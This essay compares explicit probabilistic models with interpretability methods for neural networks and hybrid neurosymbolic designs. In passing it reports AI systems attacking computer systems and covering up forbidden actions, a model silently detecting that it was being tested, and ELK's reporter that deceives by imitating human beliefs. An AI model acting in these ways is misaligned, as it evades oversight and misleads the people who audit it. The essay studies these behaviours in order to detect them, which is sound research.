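The strongest reply to Wentworth's argument is that names in a hand-built model usually indicate how to obtain the variables' values. The value of "season" can come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Removing the names therefore turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

The network with swapped labels predicts that 30.4% of X-rays will be positive, but if the original tables were accurate, the clinic's records will show 20.8%. Anyone who compares the two figures can find the mistake, which they could not do with the random strings as labels.

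Wentworth answered that variables in large human-written programs also come to mean something other than what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. The warning is fair, but a programmer who finds such a bug knows what the variable was supposed to mean and can correct it.

This reply fails when a program invents the variable. Imagine a program with records of only three things about patients in the population that the ASIA network describes: whether they smoke, whether their X-ray is abnormal and whether they are short of breath. It looks for a hidden variable with two values that makes the three independent once its value is known. Apart from swapping the two values, there is exactly one solution:

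| | Lung cancer | Bronchitis | Hidden variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 5.5% | 45% | 29% |
| Smokers in this group | 91% | 67% | 86% |
| Abnormal X-rays in this group | 98% | 12% | 25% |
| Breathless patients in this group | 81% | 81% | 83% |

The hidden variable matches neither disease. A researcher might call it "smoker's lung", which would make it look like a diagnosis. The model reproduces the joint distribution of the three recorded variables exactly, so no one could ever find the error by collecting more records of the same kind. Someone would have to examine the patients for something other than those three variables.

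*Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that earlier research focused on where latent variables belong in a graph and overlooked what they mean. It uses several language models to propose meanings. A proposed meaning still needs testing against new observations, because without that it may be no better than the label "smoker's lung".

Wentworth's conclusion is therefore too strong for hand-built models whose variables people can measure. It is much more convincing for models with learned latent variables, which are the graphical models that come closest to doing what neural networks do.

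### Two networks and a diamond

An AI's knowledge could be laid out in a Bayesian network and still be unusable, because the people reading it think in different concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show how this could happen in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some videos look good only because someone has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to train a second program, the reporter, to reveal it.

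Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI predicts by inference in a Bayesian network, and that people understand the vault through a different network. The human network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter could search these points for the diamond and check which human category its position falls into. This reporter is called the direct translator.

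A different reporter, the human simulator, does not use most of the AI's network and calculates what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

People can only train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. In those cases the honest reporter and the simulator agree, so the training data can't favour the honest one. If people label some cases wrongly, the data favour the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

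The report considers many remedies and looks for a case where each would fail:

- **Prefer the simpler reporter.** The simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs, while the translator needs only a few definitions. But in a sufficiently large AI network, defining a diamond in terms of the AI's variables could be more complicated than modelling the human.
- **Prefer the faster reporter.** The translator can reuse the AI's own inferences, but it may have to look at a vast number of variables. Christiano and colleagues find this remedy more hopeful than the previous one, though they have no guarantee that it works.
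- **Teach people the AI's network.** People could adopt whichever network predicts the videos best. But that network might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people still couldn't say whether the diamond was safe.

In all these cases, anyone can inspect every variable and probability in the AI's network, but there is no dependable way to find the combination that means "the diamond is in the vault". Christiano and colleagues think finding it may be possible. They compare the task to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe, where the right correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it. But they wanted a method that works for any network and had not found one.

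They also expect real AI systems to reason in messier ways than by inference in one Bayesian network. They chose the Bayesian network as a simple test that any good method should pass. The example shows that an explicit graph doesn't guarantee grounding, but it is a thought experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how often translation would fail in practice.

### When two models must share a variable

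There is some reason to expect translation to succeed often. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Neural networks also appear to contain many human concepts. Sceptics reply that today's networks may share our concepts only because they learn from text and photographs that people made.

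Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

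The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any one region. Once we know that temperature, learning how molecules move in one region gives us almost no information about how they move in a distant region.

If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's determines Alice's. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. Alice could compute her variable from either X₁ or X₂, so it contains only information they share, and she can therefore also compute it from Bob's. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so translation works in both directions.

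Alice needs redundancy to get this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be computable from X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her variable must be computable from X₂ too.

The theorem also holds approximately. For example, Carol has a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities almost always match. After she sees one, her remaining uncertainty about the other averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a single fair coin flip. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

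Cancer in the lung cancer network satisfies mediation between X-ray and Dyspnoea but fails redundancy badly. Knowing the X-ray result removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty about cancer, and knowing whether the patient is breathless removes about a twentieth. Another model could predict both findings perfectly without any variable that corresponds to cancer. If each patient had dozens of independent tests, a doctor could divide the tests into two batches, and either batch would be almost enough for a diagnosis. Cancer would then be close to a natural latent. The vault is a harder case because once the camera has been tampered with, its picture no longer determines whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails.

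Natural latents do not always exist, and they can be fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two distributions are nearly the same but their natural latents need not match. It also offers a partial fix, whose guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim. According to *A summary of condensation*, it gives assumptions under which two agents will use the same latent variables. *Condensation and relevance* connects the theory to a definition of "symbolic" information as information arranged so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it. The birth date on an identity card is symbolic in this sense, but the quality of a painting is not, because judging it requires looking at the whole canvas. Condensation is still at an early stage. *Research directions in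 condensation* calls for better developed examples and works through a simple one about biased dice.

A learner can have a guarantee about its latent variables without having a readable graph. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves one for LeJEPA, a neural learner, in worlds whose hidden variables change over time according to fixed rules plus random noise. LeJEPA recovers these variables up to a linear transformation, which means each learned variable may be a weighted sum of several real ones. If the real variables were an object's position and speed, LeJEPA might learn two different mixtures of them. The proof doesn't identify which combination of the two gives speed, but a researcher with enough examples of known speed could find it by ordinary linear regression.

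## The case for opaque learners examined after training

The main argument for opaque learners is that the modeller doesn't need to know the right variables. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network has to choose the variables first, and more data won't make up for a missing one. The ASIA network has no variable for pneumonia, so it can't diagnose pneumonia, however many records a hospital collects. LeJEPA's designers, by contrast, never specified which variables it should learn. Training an opaque learner produces whatever internal features help with prediction, including some that nobody would have thought of naming, and researchers can study them afterwards.

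Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one such feature, a variable no modeller would have put in a graph. A neuron, one of the small units that make up much of a network, at first detected the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Large neural networks also do things in 2026 that no hand-built graphical model does. A single language model can summarise a patient's letter, translate it, answer questions about it and write software to analyse the clinic's records. To match this with a graphical model, someone would have to list variables for everything a letter might mention. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes that the newest models solve more problems without writing out their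 reasoning, and that some AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Nobody drew a graph of these systems beforehand, so anyone who wants to know why they acted as they did has to examine them afterwards.

A trained network is at least convenient to study. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that it is a closed system in which researchers can observe and change every internal value. They can therefore carry out thousands of interventions that no doctor could carry out on a patient.

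### Finding features

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This often seemed to fail. Cammarata, for example, recalls a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

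Researchers began to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the model they wanted to interpret. The second model rewrites those activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person or a language model then names each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it.

A probe instead starts with a named concept. It is a simple classifier trained to predict that concept from the activations. If a probe could predict from the eight intermediate units of the hospital's small neural network whether a patient smokes, the units would contain that information, but the network might not use it. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To learn what a feature does, researchers have to trace its effects or change its value.

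### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influenced each other, and finally the output, for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute, made of sparse features, for the layers of neurons in the model.
2. Run this replacement model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine how information moves between words, and with them fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.
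3. Draw an arrow between two features and give it a weight, which is the first feature's activation times its influence on the second. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
4. Remove the weak nodes, group similar features together and name the groups.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula in the third step and describes the result as an approximation of the model's computation. The fourth step used to take a lot of human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces that work by grouping features automatically, and *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and the descriptions. Researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the original method, and their results are on Neuronpedia.

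An attribution graph has nodes, arrows and numbers like a Bayesian network, but it applies to one prompt, while the lung cancer graph applies to every patient. A neural network's weights are the same for every prompt, so it would be better to read those. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard even when the features are interpretable. Many features have to share a much narrower channel between layers, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens (words and word fragments). Unlike an arrow in the lung cancer network, which represents somebody's claim about patients, a large weight between two features may be only a side effect of limited space.

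The benchmark MIB tests attribution methods, which rank the parts of a model by importance. The tester keeps the top-ranked parts, changes the values of the rest and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that led MIB's public ranking in September 2026. But MIB's largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and one of the benchmark's main tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Success on MIB is therefore weak evidence of how well a method explains long chains of reasoning.

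### Swapping values between two inputs

In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a small causal graph as a hypothesis about how a network works, matches the graph's variables to parts of the network, and tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. The test uses interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace some of its internal values with the values it computes on another input.

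In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at a particular location and then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations at the chosen location.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but put the recorded activations in that location.

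If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 from the second input to 3 from the first and outputs 12.

This result would not be enough, because each number in the second input is 3 higher than in the first. A location that stored y + z would lead to 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With 2, 4 and 7 as the second input, every hypothesis predicts a different output:

| What the location stores | Output after the swap |
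|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| x + y | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| x + z | 11 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + y + z | 13 |

Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the graph's prediction.

The same test could compare the hospital's neural network with the lung cancer graph. Suppose three of the network's eight intermediate units seem to encode the background risk from smoking and pollution. The first patient is a non-smoker in a low-pollution area with a positive X-ray and dyspnoea, and the network gives a 1% chance of cancer. The second is a smoker in a highly polluted area with neither finding, and the network gives 0.3%. The second patient's background risk is 5%, or odds of 0.053, and the first patient's two findings multiply the odds by 9.75. If the three units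 do encode background risk, copying their values from the second patient's run into the first's should raise the output to about 34%. Such a jump would be hard to explain in any other way, since neither patient's own result exceeds 1%.

### Results of the swap tests

Geiger and colleagues also tried a harder task with pairs of sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The network had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. BERT, a general-purpose language model, reached 88% accuracy, while an older type of network reached 46%. The swaps showed that BERT had partly learned the tree-shaped logic behind the correct answers, which compares matching phrases and then combines the results. They revealed no such structure in the older network. This is evidence that training can find useful variables, although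 BERT was helped by training that included the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases.

One graph doesn't always describe how a network does even simple addition. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested each layer by swapping activations between inputs. The first four layers held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the full sum was left. In the layers between, the partial sums explained the results of some swaps but not others, with x + y explaining the most. The network seems to represent different quantities for different inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues combined several graphs and applied each one to the inputs it described well. The more inputs the combined graphs covered, the less accurately they predicted the results of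 the swaps. A graph with no intermediate steps would pass every test, but it wouldn't explain how the network computes the sum.

High interchange accuracy can also be meaningless. A variable in the graph rarely matches a single neuron, so researchers search for a transformation of the activations that isolates it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights could not do the task about Mary and John, but the transformation supplied the structure needed to reach 100% interchange accuracy on it. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear transformations, but they will then miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler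 transformations were enough as training went on, as one would expect if the networks were gradually acquiring the structure themselves.

A hospital can get a graph from a Bayesian network or from a neural network analysed with attribution graphs or causal abstraction, but the neural network's graph only approximates the model. A Bayesian network consists of its graph and tables, so a radiologist who changes the false-positive rate in a table also changes the predictions. Editing the graph of a neural network leaves the network unchanged. To correct the network, someone has to find the matching weights or activations, alter them and check for side effects. Either model may misrepresent lung cancer, and the graph of a neural network may also misrepresent the network.

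### How readable neurons are

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern networks, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

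Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts are more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact.

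If neurons are readable, researchers can build attribution graphs from them without training a substitute, such as an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that graphs built from neurons are about as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers silenced a neuron and then replaced its strong activations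 with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that this method could repair.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the first of these tests to 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. At ten seconds per neuron, reading 286,000 would take about 99 eight-hour days, roughly half the time needed for MILDEW's tables, but for only one token. inneratom-ai also found that the rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of the active neurons in their model, not 7.8%, if the count includes the group that processes every token.

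A graph for one narrow behaviour might need far fewer neurons. But given these figures, a graph that preserved a large model's predictions in general would probably be too large for anyone to read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

### Translating activations into text

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

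*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes detected that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The auditors confirmed their findings with other methods.

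Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful or readable, so the two language models could in principle develop a private code in which a fluent sentence doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had good reason to check the descriptions, which they found became more informative during training.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses another technique to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique uncovered reasoning that never appeared in the output, but the paper also concludes that much more automatic processing goes on underneath these concepts. A text description of a model's activity may be enough to alert an auditor, but unlike a causal graph, it doesn't let the auditor calculate how the output would change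 if one internal value were different.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation of an opaque model can be unfaithful to it. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among the other 10%.

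An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a program that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. Someone who took that model as an explanation would conclude that the program used race, when it did not. For important decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read from the start, and she thinks it need not be less accurate.

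Interchange interventions can refute the explanation in the example about race. Take two defendants of different races with the same age and criminal history. If the program used race, swapping the internal values that carry it should change the result. But age and criminal history are the program's only inputs, so the two defendants produce identical internal values and the swap changes nothing. The explanation fails even though it predicted many outputs correctly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against such "just-so" stories. They argue that researchers can hold their explanations to the strictest standards of experimental testing because they can measure and change a network's internal values exactly.

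Their theory is also a reply to the claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A graph of the adding network could leave out every individual neuron and still predict the result of every swap between its variables. It would be incomplete but accurate, like a street map that doesn't show the houses.

But few explanations of large networks meet this standard so far. The graphs for GPT-2's middle layers were only partly accurate, even though the task was just adding three numbers, and Sutter and colleagues' results mean that even a perfect score needs scrutiny. Explanations of Bayesian networks can also be unfaithful, as the errors in factor arguments showed. But if the network is of moderate size, a doctor can check the probability by exact inference.

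Rudin's advice is easiest to follow where a readable model is available, as it probably would be for a bank screening mortgage applications using a dozen facts about each applicant. Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model, but an auditor can examine one with several imperfect methods and see whether they agree, as the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 did.

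## The case for combining neural networks with explicit probabilistic structure

Rudin's advice to start with a readable model is hard to follow when the data are images or free text. Nobody can write a table that gives the probability of cancer for every possible arrangement of pixels. Some researchers therefore use neural networks to recognise things, propose hypotheses or estimate probabilities, and an explicit probabilistic model to represent the knowledge and carry out the reasoning. Tenenbaum, for example, proposes that language models write small probabilistic programs. How much of the system a person can read depends on how the designers divide the tasks between the two parts.

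### Neural networks inside a logic program

In ProbLog, the language of probabilistic facts and strict rules, a modeller specifies the probability of each basic fact. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended the language so that a neural network can supply the probability instead. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) formally defines a DeepProbLog program as a ProbLog program plus a set of "neural predicates", each pairing a statement with the network that estimates its probability.

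Suppose a program uses a neural network to read two handwritten digits and a single rule to add them. For the first image, the network gives a probability of 0.8 to a 3 and 0.2 to an 8. For the second, it gives 0.9 to a 5 and 0.1 to a 0. A total of 8 can come from 3 + 5 or from 8 + 0, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The same calculation can train the network. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) explains that the software turns the rules into an arithmetic circuit, fills in the network's outputs and calculates how the answer would change with each output. If the correct total is 8, a small increase in the probability that the first digit is a 3 raises the probability of that total nine times as much as the same increase for an 8, because the second image is nine times as likely to be a 5 as a 0. The network can therefore learn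 to recognise digits from totals alone.

A person can read the addition rule and the probabilities for each digit image, but not how the network got from pixels to probabilities. Separating the rule from the network makes mistakes easier to find, even if most of them come from the network and nobody needed addition explained. If a total is wrong, someone can look at the two digits and see which one the network misread. A programmer can also replace addition with multiplication without retraining the network.

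### Neural networks inside a graph

In Microsoft Research's *Neural Graphical Models*, the modeller supplies a graph and a neural network learns the functions along its edges. The network takes all the variables as inputs and outputs a prediction for each one. It is trained to fit the data and to have no path between two variables unless the graph allows one. If the graph has arrows, a prediction may depend only on the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. In the lung cancer graph, the prediction for Smoker could use Cancer and Pollution but not the X-ray.

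The software finds forbidden paths by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path between an input and an output, then adding up the products. It uses absolute values because two paths of strength 2 and −2 would otherwise cancel out and hide the connection.

A doctor can read from the graph which variables depend directly on which others, and one trained network can predict any of them. But a radiologist can no longer correct the X-ray's false-positive rate by editing a table entry. The graph also needs its own justification, because predictive accuracy may not show which graph is right. Microsoft Research trained two of these models on records of almost four million US births, with a different graph for each, and their accuracy was similar.

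Relational Bayesian networks apply one formula to every object of a kind, much as Markov logic applies one rule to every person. In an example from *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Probabilistic Reasoning on Graph Data* (Pojer, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), each node of a graph may have a star. The formula takes a node's base value and adds 0.5 for every triangle the node belongs to. A node with a base value of 0.3 and three triangles scores 1.8, which the logistic function converts into an 86% probability of having a star.

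A graph neural network predicts properties of connected objects. It gives each object a list of numbers, updates the list several times using the neighbours' lists, and converts the final list into probabilities. Pojer and colleagues point out that a relational Bayesian network needs the same kind of conditional probabilities, so the neural network can replace one of its formulas. The combined model can then reason backwards through the neural network to infer an object's unknown features from its known label. They say DeepProbLog does not support arbitrary queries of this kind.

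They also proved that a large class of graph neural networks can be translated exactly into the formula language. The translation contains the same weights, multiplied and added as before, so it is no easier to understand than the original. This supports the objection that symbolic form does little to make a model readable unless the names are meaningful and the model is small.

The readable part is the knowledge around the neural network. Pojer and colleagues tested its value on grids of 1,024 nodes, each labelled +1 or −1. An ordinary graph neural network predicts each label separately, so it can't make the predictions for neighbouring nodes fit together. They added a statement that the share of a node's neighbours with the same label should be close to an estimated value, then searched for the most probable labelling of the whole grid. Here are the results for one standard type of graph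 neural network:

| Neighbouring pairs with the same label | Are the node features informative? | Accuracy of the network alone | Accuracy with the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | No | 52% | 91% |
| 7% | No | 49% | 96% |
| 56% | Yes | 72% | 93% |
| 97% | Yes | 95% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the features contain no information about the labels, so the improvement must come from the training nodes' known labels, which the added statement brings into the calculation. In the last row, the network was already nearly right. The method for estimating the shares assumes that they change gradually across the graph, which is true of these artificial grids but may not be true of real data.

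### Language models that propose equations

In all these designs, a person writes the rules or the graph. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives that job to a language model and uses Bayesian methods to test what it writes. The agent looks for the equations that govern a system, using as few experiments as possible:

1. Start with a few measurements and a library of candidate laws, and fit each law's parameters to the data.
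2. Give each law a weight, which approximates its posterior probability.
3. Find the experiment on which the weighted laws disagree most, and run it.
4. Compare the best law's predictions with the data. If the error is too large, show the language model the measurements and the current laws, and ask for new ones.
5. Refit and reweight all the laws, drop the least probable ones and return to the third step.

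The language model only proposes laws, and numerical software does the rest. In the chemistry tests, a law's weight is proportional to L / n^(k/2), where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the law, n is the number of measurements and k is the number of parameters. With 25 measurements, a law with two more parameters than another gets the same weight only if it makes the data 25 times as likely.

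Suppose an experiment must distinguish between two remaining laws for the speed of a reaction, 2C / (1 + C) and √C, where C is the concentration of the starting substance. At a concentration of 1, both predict a speed of 1, so a measurement there wouldn't help. At 0.25 they predict 0.4 and 0.5, which a noisy instrument might not tell apart. At 100 they predict about 2 and 10, so one measurement would probably be enough.

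Murphy tested the agent on 57 simulated enzyme reactions with seven adjustable inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It began with three measurements and chose 22 more. It needed fewer experiments to predict well than LLM-AutoSciLab, a rival agent that combines a language model with an automatic search for formulas. It also did better than a language model that predicted the results directly from the data. Murphy gives three examples of the laws found after 15 measurements, where an error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

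| True law | Law found by Murphy's agent | Its error | LLM-AutoSciLab's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed levels off as concentration rises | The same law | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | The true law times three unnecessary factors | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Speed follows a power of concentration | A law that levels off | 0.115 | 0.018 |

For the reaction with an inhibitor, LLM-AutoSciLab produced a formula that raises temperature to the power of 25.8 and multiplies the result by a constant of about 10⁻⁶⁹. The formula is explicit, but a chemist would learn almost nothing from it. In the last row, Murphy's agent produced a tidy but wrong law, which implies that the reaction stops speeding up at high concentrations. A chemist could see this implication by reading the law and check it with one more measurement.

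The agent also learned models of simulated diabetes patients, starting with two six-hour recordings and choosing four more combinations of meals and insulin doses. It predicted the effects of new combinations more accurately than the alternatives. The simulator has 13 hidden variables, while one learned model has six, including one for the lasting effect of insulin and one for the delay in the glucose sensor. Murphy scores the agent on its predictions rather than on whether it recovers the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results. A doctor could therefore be wrong to treat the variables in such a model as parts of the body, even after reading every equation and finding the forecasts reliable.

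In a test on simulated neurons, whose ion channels open and close at random, the model's error for one neuron was 0.38 when its equations included this randomness and 7.41 when they did not.

People can read the laws, their weights and the experiments, but they can't see why the language model proposed one law and not another. This matters less than it would in a system without testing, because a bad proposal soon loses its weight. A missing proposal is more serious, because the weights always sum to one, and a law with 95% of the weight is therefore only the best on the list. The fourth step is a safeguard, but it works only if the language model can propose a better law. Enzyme chemistry has textbook laws, and the agent started with nine standard mechanisms, so a field without these would be a harder test.

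Other projects use language models in a similar way. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes models in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. The agent keeps or reverses each change depending on how well the model predicts held-out data and whether the sampling software reports problems. Given data with outliers, it moved from a straight-line model to one that treats some points as contaminated. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Macke and Gedon, 2026) argues that most such systems rely on hand-designed procedures, and recasts the search for a model as sampling from a probability distribution over models.

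*Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)* proposes training a language model on data generated by Stan programs, so that it learns to write the program that would explain a new dataset. Language models trained on tables can already approximate Bayesian predictions, but they don't show what model they have inferred, as a Stan program would. In a forum discussion of *AutoStan*, one Stan user called explainability a harder problem than overfitting, while another liked that people can at least understand what the agent is doing. Both may be right, since only people who know Stan and have time to check a program can read it.

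### Hypotheses written as sentences

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that predicts events without having goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building it from two parts. A world model would generate causal theories, and a neural "inference machine" would answer questions by approximating a weighted average over those theories. A theory gets more weight the better it explains the data and the more briefly it can be stated. If two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an action a 0% chance of causing harm while the other gives 80%, the answer should be 40%.

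The argument for separating the two parts is that describing how the world works can be much easier than answering questions about it. In the paper's example, the nine rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. That network can learn from any number of games simulated with the rules.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a later version from the nonprofit LawZero. Its main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates how likely one statement is, given others. Each statement is a true-or-false variable named by an ordinary sentence. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

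Before training, software would sort the data into factual statements and communication acts. Factual statements are direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs. Nearly everything else is a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the society wrote this. The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence.

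Suppose a new remedy has a 10% chance of working. Its seller would be 90% likely to advertise it if it worked and 80% likely if it didn't, so an advertisement raises the chance that it works to only 11%. A careful laboratory would be 90% likely to report success if the remedy worked and 5% likely if it didn't, so a report of success raises the chance to 67%. A model trained only to continue text could learn to repeat the advertisement. The Predictor is supposed to treat the advertisement as something to explain, and whether the remedy works is part of the explanation.

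A second neural network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on a question. If someone asks whether a smoker will have a positive X-ray, it might propose "the patient has lung cancer". The Predictor then estimates the probability of that statement and the probability of a positive X-ray in either case. With the figures from the lung cancer network, the answer would be

0.032 × 0.90 + 0.968 × 0.20 = 0.222

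or 22.2%. The user would see the statement about cancer along with the answer. Unlike an explanation that someone constructs afterwards, this statement takes part in the calculation.

### How far Scientist AI resembles a graphical model

Variable elimination performs the same calculation in a Bayesian network. The variables have names, some are latent, and the Explainer can arrange them in a directed acyclic graph. The Predictor must also distinguish between observing a variable and setting it.

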